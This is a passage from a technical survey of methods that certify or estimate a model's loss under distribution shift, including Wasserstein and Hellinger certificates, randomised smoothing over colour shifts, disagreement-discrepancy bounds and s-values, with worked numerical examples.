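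Computing $\Delta(t)$ exactly is usually intractable for a deep network, so Chu derives a concave upper bound for each layer and combines them. The outputs of tanh units level off at −1 and 1. If the input to a layer of 16 such units changes by a distance $t$, the output changes by at most $8\tanh(t/8)$, whereas the Lipschitz bound is $t$. The two bounds are nearly equal at $t = 1$, but at $t = 8$ the new bound is 6.1, and it never exceeds 8. Linear layers and ReLU units do not level off, so the two bounds are the same for them, and a network built only from such layers gains nothing from this method.

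Chu tested the concave certificate on a regression problem with 1,000 random points in Madrid's road network. A neural network with two layers of 16 tanh units predicted the shortest travel time from each point to the city centre, and the loss was the absolute error. For all radii up to 0.001, the concave certificate was below the Lipschitz bound. It was also steadier during training than a common estimate that multiplies the average slope at the data by the radius. That estimate is not a certificate, because it can be lower than the true worst case.

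This is a real improvement over the Lipschitz bound, but the ball in this experiment also allowed the recorded travel times to change, and it counted each unit of time as a distance of only 0.0001. At a radius of 0.001, every travel time could therefore move 10 units away from the prediction, so even an exact certificate would have to allow the average error to rise by at least 10 units.

The loss also has to suit the distance. Chu proves that with squared error and a type-1 ball, a linear model's worst-case loss is infinite at every positive radius. Moving 1% of the data by $100\rho$ gives the same type-1 distance as moving all of it by $\rho$, but can add about 100 times as much squared error. Moving a smaller share farther adds more, without limit. A type-2 ball avoids this because it squares the distances too.

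The curve $\Delta(t)$ depends on the most vulnerable example at each distance, which is why the upper bound was loose in the earlier five-point example.

### Shifts made of known transformations

Tinting a photograph changes thousands of pixel values, so it can be a large shift in pixel distance, even though three numbers are enough to describe it. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) measures such a shift by the size of those numbers. The method randomly changes the input before passing it to the network, and it doesn't require a limit on how sharply the network's output changes with its input.

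For colour, the parameters $\theta = (\theta_R, \theta_G, \theta_B)$ give the number of times to double the red, green and blue in an image. A value of 1 doubles a colour and −1 halves it. Afterwards, the whole image is rescaled so that its highest value is 1. The proof then has four steps:

1. Take an image and a version of it shifted by $\theta$. Before classifying either, apply another colour shift $\delta$, drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction.
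2. Two colour shifts in a row add up. The network therefore sees the original image with a total shift of $\delta$, or with a total shift of $\theta+\delta$.
3. These totals follow two bell curves whose centres are $\|\theta\|$ apart. The network's chance of being right can differ between them only as far as the curves fail to overlap, which is $2\Phi(\|\theta\|/2\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.
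4. This expression is concave in $\|\theta\|$, so the average difference over all images is at most its value at the average shift.

If the average colour shift is at most $\rho$, the accuracy $A$ of the randomised model satisfies

$$A_Q \ge A_P - \big(2\Phi(\rho/2\sigma) - 1\big)$$

Accuracy is guaranteed to fall by at most 4 points when $\rho$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, 20 points when it is half of $\sigma$, and 38 points when the two are equal. With $\sigma = 1$, doubling the red in every image can lower accuracy by no more than 38 points. Increasing $\sigma$ makes the guaranteed accuracy fall more slowly as $\rho$ grows, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, so the starting accuracy is usually lower.

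Kumar and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-110, an image network, on the small photos of CIFAR-10. Computing a certificate with 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds. The certified accuracy was often higher than the actual accuracy of an ordinary network under random shifts of colour, hue, or brightness and saturation. For small shifts, it was also fairly close to the actual accuracy of a network that had trained on randomly shifted images but did not randomise its inputs at test time. Training on varied images may therefore provide much of the practical benefit, although the guarantee depends on randomising inputs at test time.

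In another version, the network receives only one colour channel, picked at random. A colour shift multiplies a whole channel by one number, and rescaling the channel removes that number. No such shift can then affect the result, so the certified accuracy was 87.1% at every radius. For hue, represented as an angle, a suitable random rotation has the same effect.

The method also works with random noise added to the pixels. In effect, the noise gives the accuracy of any network a Lipschitz constant of about $0.4/\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ this is 1.6, so a shift within a radius of 0.05 lowers accuracy by at most 8 points. This bound applies directly to the error rate, for which the ordinary Lipschitz bound is useless. However, covering larger pixel changes takes more noise.

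When the shift is restricted to known transformations, the distance between two images is infinite if no value of $\theta$ turns one into the other exactly. The colour certificate therefore does not cover a sketch of a dog, or even a tinted photograph with a slight blur. The brightness transformation adds the same amount to every pixel before rescaling, so it would not cover the uneven brightness that caused problems in the scans of Chinese handwriting. Kumar and colleagues note that fixed transformations may not suit more complex changes, and suggest weather and facial expressions as cases for future work.

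### Letting only named variables change

In medicine, the variables often have names and meanings, so an expert can specify which of them might change. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, sort the variables into three groups. The distribution of $Z$ stays fixed. The distribution of $W$ may change for given values of $Z$. The remaining variables, $V$, keep their relation to both. This splits the source distribution into three factors, of which only the middle one changes:

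$$P(V \mid W, Z)\; P(W \mid Z)\; P(Z)$$

If the shift is in how doctors order a blood test, $W$ would be whether they order it and $Z$ would be the patient information they use to decide, while the patient population stays the same. If the shift is in the mix of patients, $Z$ would be empty and $W$ would contain age and medical history. The chance of disease for a given age and history would stay fixed, which assumes that the biology does not change.

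The user also chooses a share $s$, such as 60%. The worst case is the highest expected loss in any subsample containing that share of the data. The selection may depend only on $W$ and $Z$, and has to leave the distribution of $Z$ unchanged:

$$\max_{h}\ \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[h(W,Z)\mid Z] = s$$

Here $h$, between 0 and 1, is the chance of keeping an example, and $\mu$ is the model's expected loss for given values of $W$ and $Z$. If the share of examples kept is 60%, no kind of patient can become more than 1.67 times as common.

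The following example shows how much the choice of variables matters. Suppose half the patients are young and half are old, and doctors test half of each group. The model's error rate is 2% for tested young patients, 6% for untested young patients, 20% for tested old patients and 32% for untested old patients. Its overall error rate is 15%.

| What may change, with a share of 60% | Worst error rate |
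|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| Who gets a test, with ages fixed | 17.7% |
| Ages and who gets a test | 22.7% |
| The frequency of any individual example | 25% |
| Anything in a Hellinger ball that contains all of these shifts | 78% |

The last figure is so high because a Hellinger ball of radius 0.47 also contains distributions in which the model's mistakes are about five times as common.

Subbaswamy and colleagues found a similar difference between shifts for a real diagnostic model. When the distribution of all the features could change, the worst 60% of patients had a very different age distribution from the full sample, but it stayed about the same when only test ordering could change. A hospital considering a new testing policy would learn little from a worst case with a very different mix of ages.

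The example assumed that we know the error rate for every combination of age and testing. With detailed medical histories, nearly every patient is a different combination, so the expected loss $\mu$ has to be estimated with another model. Subbaswamy and colleagues fit that model and a cut-off for the worst subsample on part of the data, then use the observed losses in the rest to correct for errors in the fit. They prove that, under certain conditions, the error of the final estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ even if the fitted models improve more slowly, and that the estimate has approximate confidence intervals.

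The result is still an estimate of the worst case, not an upper bound on it. If the fitted model selects the wrong patients, their subsample is less bad than the worst one. The estimate then tends to understate the worst case, which a safety guarantee must not do.

The method also can't create situations that are missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where things happen that never happen in an emergency department, so emergency department data alone can't show how a model would perform in intensive care. Interpreting the result as the effect of a new policy also requires assuming that $Z$ includes everything that affects both the decision to test and the outcome. If doctors order tests for patients who look unwell, and nobody records how the patients look, a subsample with fewer tests will also contain healthier patients. The calculation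 would then mix up the effect of testing less with the effect of treating healthier people.

### When the real shift falls outside the set

Each assumption lowers the worst-case error by excluding some distributions, and the guarantee no longer holds if the new domain is one of them. A hospital that orders fewer tests may also see older patients. In the example, its error rate could then reach 22.7%, above the 17.7% maximum calculated with ages fixed. The Hellinger bound of 78% would still hold, but few people could rely on a model with only that guarantee.

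A guarantee need not lapse completely if only a small part of the new data is outside the set. Suppose the worst error rate over the set is $C$, and a share $r$ of the new domain's examples could be anything, while the rest form a distribution inside the set. The error rate is then at most

$$(1-r)\,C + r$$

With a worst case of 17.7%, the formula gives 21.8% if 5% of the examples fall outside the assumption and 34% if 20% do. It works for any of the assumptions above, as long as the worst case is a true bound. But it requires a limit on $r$, which source data alone cannot provide.

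## How large should the ball be, and can anyone check that a new domain lies inside it?

A certificate bounds a model's loss in a new domain only if that domain lies within $\rho$ of the source distribution. Whoever deploys the model has to choose the radius $\rho$ and find some reason to believe that the new domain lies inside it. Gokavarapu and colleagues formally assume that the domain lies inside the radius, which the user either fixes by design or estimates from samples with a stated confidence. Fixing the radius by design needs no data, but it does not measure how far real domains lie from the source.

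### Setting the radius from the source domains

With several source domains, a user can measure how much they differ and assume that new domains differ by about as much. Suppose three clinics supply equal numbers of patient records. The disease that the model looks for affects 10% of patients at the first clinic, 20% at the second and 30% at the third, and nothing else differs. When only label frequencies change, as Weber and colleagues show, the Hellinger distance depends only on the frequencies $p_k$ and $q_k$ of each label:

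$$H(P,Q)^2 = 1 - \sum_k \sqrt{p_k\,q_k}$$

The table compares each clinic with the other two pooled:

| Clinic left out | Sick patients there | Sick patients in the other two | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 25% | 0.14 |
| Second | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Third | 30% | 15% | 0.13 |

The largest distance, 0.14, is a natural choice of radius. With this radius, the Hellinger certificate gives a certified error of 25% for a model with an error rate of 10% on the pooled records.

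Suppose a specialist clinic opens where 60% of patients have the disease. Its distance from the pooled records is 0.30, about twice the radius. If the model classifies every healthy patient correctly but misses half of the sick ones, its error rate is 10% on the pooled records and 30% at the new clinic. That is above the certified 25%, but the certificate is still correct because the clinic lies outside the radius it covers. The distances between the three general clinics could not have shown how far away a specialist clinic would be.

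New domains of a familiar kind can also lie farther out than any known one. Suppose a user fixes the centre of the ball and measures the distance from it to $k$ spare domains. If these and the new domain are random draws from one population, each of the $k+1$ domains is equally likely to be the farthest, so the new one lies beyond all the others with probability $1/(k+1)$. That probability is 25% with three spare domains and 5% with 19.

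Some methods, such as Wasserstein matching, train a network to shrink the distances between its source domains in representation space. After training, those distances can be much smaller than the distance to an unseen domain, so the spare domains should not be used in training.

### Why distances are hard to estimate

A user who already has examples from the new domain can try to measure its distance directly, although the domain is then no longer strictly unseen. These examples are usually unlabelled. Weber and colleagues point out that if the relation between label and input stays the same, the Hellinger distance between two domains equals the distance between their input distributions. Unlabelled examples would then be enough in principle, but Weber and colleagues wrote in 2022 that estimating this distance for realistic data was largely an open problem.

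The Hellinger distance between two domains can't be estimated by computing it directly between finite samples from them. Two sets of photographs normally have no image in common, so the distance between the sets is 1 even if both came from the same camera.

A classifier trained to tell the two domains apart can show that the new domain lies outside the ball, but not that it lies inside. If the classifier correctly recognises 95% of the images from each domain, the Hellinger distance between them is at least 0.75, because sorting images into two groups cannot increase the distance. If it does no better than guessing, the distance could still be large, since a better classifier might tell the domains apart.

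The Wasserstein distance between two samples is easier to compute, but it can be far from the distance between the distributions that produced them. With $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the worst-case error shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$, and Chu gives the same rate for the transport budget in a bound on generalisation. The rate is slow because the examples have to fill the space. Halving the gaps between points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many in a square and $2^d$ times as many in $d$ dimensions. The PACS features used with Cert-DG have 128 dimensions, so halving the error could take $2^{128} \approx 3\times10^{38}$ times as much data.

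Suppose someone draws two samples of 1,000 points from the same distribution, which has 128 independent normal features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The true distance is 0, but the type-2 Wasserstein distance between the samples is more than 12. Raising every feature by 0.1 in one of the domains would make the true distance 1.1, but the sampling error would hide this change. The sample distance tends to be too large, which errs on the safe side, but a user who relied on it would conclude that even an identical domain lies far outside any useful ball.

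Real features often vary in far fewer directions than the feature space has dimensions. If the features of both domains lie on a five-dimensional surface within the 128-dimensional space, the error shrinks like $N^{-1/5}$, and halving it takes 32 times as much data. If they only lie near such a surface, the faster rate lasts until the error is about as small as their typical distance from it, so lower intrinsic dimension helps most when a rough estimate is enough.

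Another option is to compare only the means and covariances of the features. Mehra, Zhang and Hamm do this in one version of their transport score, treating the features of both domains as normally distributed. This approach needs much less data, but the resulting distance is never larger than the true type-2 Wasserstein distance, whatever shape the distributions have. So, like the classifier, it can show that a domain lies outside a ball but not that it lies inside.

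### What unlabelled data cannot show

Even perfect knowledge of the inputs would leave the labels unknown. Suppose two clinics see the same distribution of symptoms, but symptoms that indicate one of two illnesses at the first clinic indicate the other at the second. A model that chooses between the illnesses could be wrong about 5% of patients at the first clinic and 95% at the second, and no method that uses only the model and unlabelled records could distinguish the clinics. The Hellinger distance between the symptom distributions is 0, but if symptoms fully determine the illness at each clinic, the distance between the joint distributions of symptoms and illnesses is 1.

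For this reason, Gokavarapu and colleagues assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. They note that without this assumption, a bound needs an extra term for the change in labels, and that unlabelled data from the new domain can't identify that term.

A strong enough assumption can replace the missing labels. Suppose the user in the specialist clinic example knows that only the share of sick patients has changed. The model flags half of the sick patients and none of the healthy ones, so if it flags 30% of patients at the new clinic, 60% of them must be sick. The user can then calculate that the distance is 0.30, which gives a certified error of 46%. But the same information gives the actual error rate, 30%, so the user no longer needs the certificate.

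### Scoring a new domain by transport cost

Some methods use unlabelled data to assess a model without first estimating a radius. For example, Mehra, Zhang and Hamm's transport score is based on features and predicted labels, and it correlated strongly with accuracy across new domains.

Mehra, Zhang and Hamm compared the transport score with a common alternative, the average entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how undecided the model is. Entropy correlated much more weakly with accuracy (−0.39 on PACS and −0.34 on VLCS), perhaps because it ignores the source data. Computing the transport score takes about two seconds on PACS. They suggest storing the score for an ordinary test set as a reference and treating a much higher score later as a sign that the model needs adapting.

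The predicted labels add little. When the researchers used the score to compare types of network, the average correlation was −0.49 without labels, −0.51 with predicted labels and −0.55 with the new domain's true labels. Because the model itself makes the predictions, the score would also be the same at the two clinics whose symptoms have opposite meanings.

Unlike a certificate, the transport score does not give an upper bound on the loss for any domain. It can help to rank domains or raise an alarm, but using it to estimate accuracy requires labelled data from other domains, and the estimate could still be too high or too low.

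### Bounding error through disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use unlabelled data to get an upper bound on a model's error rate in one particular new domain. They look for labels that would make the model do badly there while still fitting the source data:

1. Train a second classifier, the critic, on the model's features or output scores.
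2. Train it to agree with the model on source examples and to disagree with it on examples from the new domain.
3. Calculate the disagreement discrepancy, which is the share of new examples on which the two disagree minus the share of source examples on which they disagree.
4. Add the discrepancy and a margin for sampling error to the model's error rate on the source data.

If the critic's answers were the true labels, the discrepancy would be exactly the rise in the model's error from source to new domain. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the true labels raise the error by no more than this. Write $\hat{R}_S(f)$ for the model's error on $n_S$ labelled source examples and $\hat{\Delta}$ for the discrepancy, measured with $n_T$ unlabelled examples from the new domain $T$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

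$$R_T(f) \le \hat{R}_S(f) + \hat{\Delta} + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\,\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

Suppose the source error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with the model on 4% of source examples and 34% of new ones, a discrepancy of 30 points. With 5,000 examples from each domain and 95% confidence, the sampling margin is 3.9 points, so the error rate in the new domain is at most 44%.

The critic has to be a simple classifier for the bound to be useful. An unrestricted critic that could tell the two domains apart would agree with the model on every source example and disagree on every new one, making the bound vacuous. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics. They argue that even a simple critic should be able to make the model look worse than the true labels do, because only the critic is chosen to make the model fail.

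This is plausible, but unlabelled data can't prove it. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. They support it with experiments on image datasets, including DomainNet, Office-Home and FMoW, where labels were available for checking. The bound held in nearly every case and was not vacuous even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. The few failures all involved one type of learned representation. Methods that only estimate accuracy did well on average but usually overestimated it, by more when the true accuracy was lower.

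The assumption also depends on how well training finds the critic. Counting disagreements gives no gradient to follow, so researchers train the critic on a smoother loss. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), Marchant, Cullen and colleagues prove that training on the loss Rosenfeld and Garg use can miss the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data and no limit on the critic.

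The problem arises when there are more than two classes. To maximise the discrepancy, the critic should disagree wherever an input is more likely in the new domain than in the source. With ten classes, minimising the smoother loss makes the critic disagree only where the input is more than 1.8 times as likely in the new domain as in the source. If the critic disagrees too rarely, the bound is too low to be safe.

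Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that avoids this fault. It yielded a larger discrepancy than existing losses in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested, and its advantage was clearest when they chose the new data adversarially. Their analysis assumes that the relation between input and label stays the same, so even a better critic can't detect the change at the second clinic.

The disagreement bound doesn't require a radius or an estimate of distance, as a certificate does, but the user has to assume that the model's disagreement with the critic grows more between the training domain and the new one than its disagreement with the true labels. The user also needs examples from each new domain, and the bound for one domain doesn't apply to another.

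### Finding the smallest harmful shift

A user can choose the highest tolerable loss and calculate how large a shift would have to be to reach it, instead of choosing a radius and calculating the loss. With the Hellinger certificate, this only requires solving the same bound for the radius. For a model with a source error of 10%, the smallest shift that could raise its error to 20% has a Hellinger distance of 0.10.

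Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, developed such a measure for statistical findings, such as the finding that a treatment has a positive effect. They look for the distribution $P$ closest to the source $P_0$ for which the quantity of interest, $\theta$, falls to zero, and measure closeness by the KL divergence:

$$s = \sup_{P:\,\theta(P)=0} \exp\{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)\}$$

An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough to overturn the finding. An s-value of 0 means that no reweighting of the source data can do it. When $\theta$ is the mean of a variable $Z$, finding $s$ is a search for a single number $\lambda$:

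$$s = \inf_\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{\lambda Z}\big]$$

They illustrate it with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets built to have the same regression line. All four have a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.002, so the usual significance test doesn't distinguish them. Their s-values are 0.47, 0.63, 0 and 0. The slope is therefore fragile in the first two datasets, but no reweighting could bring it to zero in the other two.

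The same method works for a model's error rate. Let $Z$ be the 0-or-1 loss minus the highest tolerable error rate, so that its mean is zero when the error rate reaches that limit. With a limit of 20%, a model with a source error of 10% has an s-value of 0.96, and one with a source error of 1% has an s-value of 0.65. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest from experience that values above 0.6 be treated as a warning, but add that the threshold should depend on how much the distribution is likely to shift. By the 0.6 threshold, even the model with a 1% error would count as unstable. Like the Hellinger certificate, the s-value for an error limit ranks models by their source error.

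Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define a version in which only a chosen variable may change its distribution, which is easier to judge. The example model has an 8% error on daytime scenes and 28% on night scenes, and 10% of the source images show night. If only the share of night scenes can change, the s-value for a 20% limit is 0.47 instead of 0.96. It corresponds to a shift in which night scenes make up 60% of the images, and someone who knows where the camera will stand can say whether that is likely. For a 30% limit the s-value is 0, because the error would reach only 28% even if every scene were at night.

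The s-value allows only reweighting, so it excludes images unlike any in the source data. The stability criterion in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, by Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), allows both reweighting and changes to the examples themselves. Moving an example from $\hat{x}$ to $x$ and changing its weight from 1 to $w$ costs

$$\theta_1\,w\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \theta_2\,\phi(w)$$

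$\theta_1$ is the penalty for moving examples and $\theta_2$ the penalty for reweighting them. The function $\phi$ is zero at $w=1$ and can be chosen to correspond to the KL divergence. Labels stay fixed and the weights must average 1. The criterion is the lowest average penalty at which the weighted loss reaches a chosen limit, so a higher value means a more stable model.

Blanchet and colleagues compared three ways of training a small neural network to predict whether Californians earn more than $50,000. Two methods designed for robustness produced more stable models than ERM. Adversarial training, which trains on altered inputs, did better when the distance put a small penalty on moving examples, and tilted ERM, which emphasises examples with high losses, did better when the penalty on reweighting was small. The pattern was similar for predicting health insurance and deaths from COVID-19.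 A user no longer has to choose a radius, but which model ranks as most stable still depends on the distance chosen.

They also measured how little a single feature had to change to raise the error rate to 40%. The income model was especially sensitive to the feature that marks a person as American Indian. A breakdown by race showed that accuracy fell from 82% to 72% for the worst-off group. Adversarial training on that one feature improved the worst group's accuracy more than training on all racial features did. Here the measure helped identify a feature worth examining, which doesn't require knowing how far any real domain lies from the source.

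For neural networks, Blanchet and colleagues search for the most damaging changes by gradient ascent. As with Cert-DG, the search can miss the worst case, and when it does, the model looks more stable than it is.

### How a fairness audit set its radius

An audit of group fairness gives an example of how researchers choose a radius in practice. Group fairness measures compare how a classifier treats different groups. Equalised odds, for instance, requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) calculate the largest disparity over a Wasserstein ball around the available data. They find how far each example lies from the decision boundary, then move the examples that increase the disparity most relative to how far they must move.

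They first showed that disparities measured on samples of 1,000 people can vary widely from sample to sample. In one test they trained a new classifier on each of 10,000 samples, and in a second they kept one classifier and changed only the sample. The disparities varied widely in both tests on some datasets, including HELOC, which contains applications for home-equity credit.

For the audit itself, they drew 1,000 HELOC applications, trained a classifier and calculated the worst-case disparity at a radius of 0.01. They repeated this 10,000 times. The worst case usually exceeded what they call the true disparity, while the ordinary estimate could fall on either side of it. But they calculated the true disparity from the full HELOC dataset, from which they had also drawn the samples, so the experiment tested protection against sampling error, not against a shift to another lender or a later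 year. They set the radius by hand rather than deriving it from a measured shift.

Their theory does allow for sampling error, by adding $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$ to the radius. This term shrinks much faster than $N^{-1/d}$ because the ball only has to give a valid bound on the disparities of the classifiers under study, and does not have to contain the true distribution. However, the constant $\alpha$ depends on the number and range of the classifier's parameters. With 1,000 examples and a radius of 0.01, the guarantee applies only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.32.

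Ehyaei and colleagues note that a guarantee is harder to achieve when the minority is small, because the same shift can affect a larger share of the group. If a group makes up 5% of the data, moving 1% of all examples across the decision boundary can change the outcome for a fifth of that group.

As in Cert-DG, the distance between examples with different labels is infinite, and here the distance between people in different groups is infinite too. Next year's applicants will almost certainly include a slightly different share of each group, so they would lie outside the ball whatever its radius.
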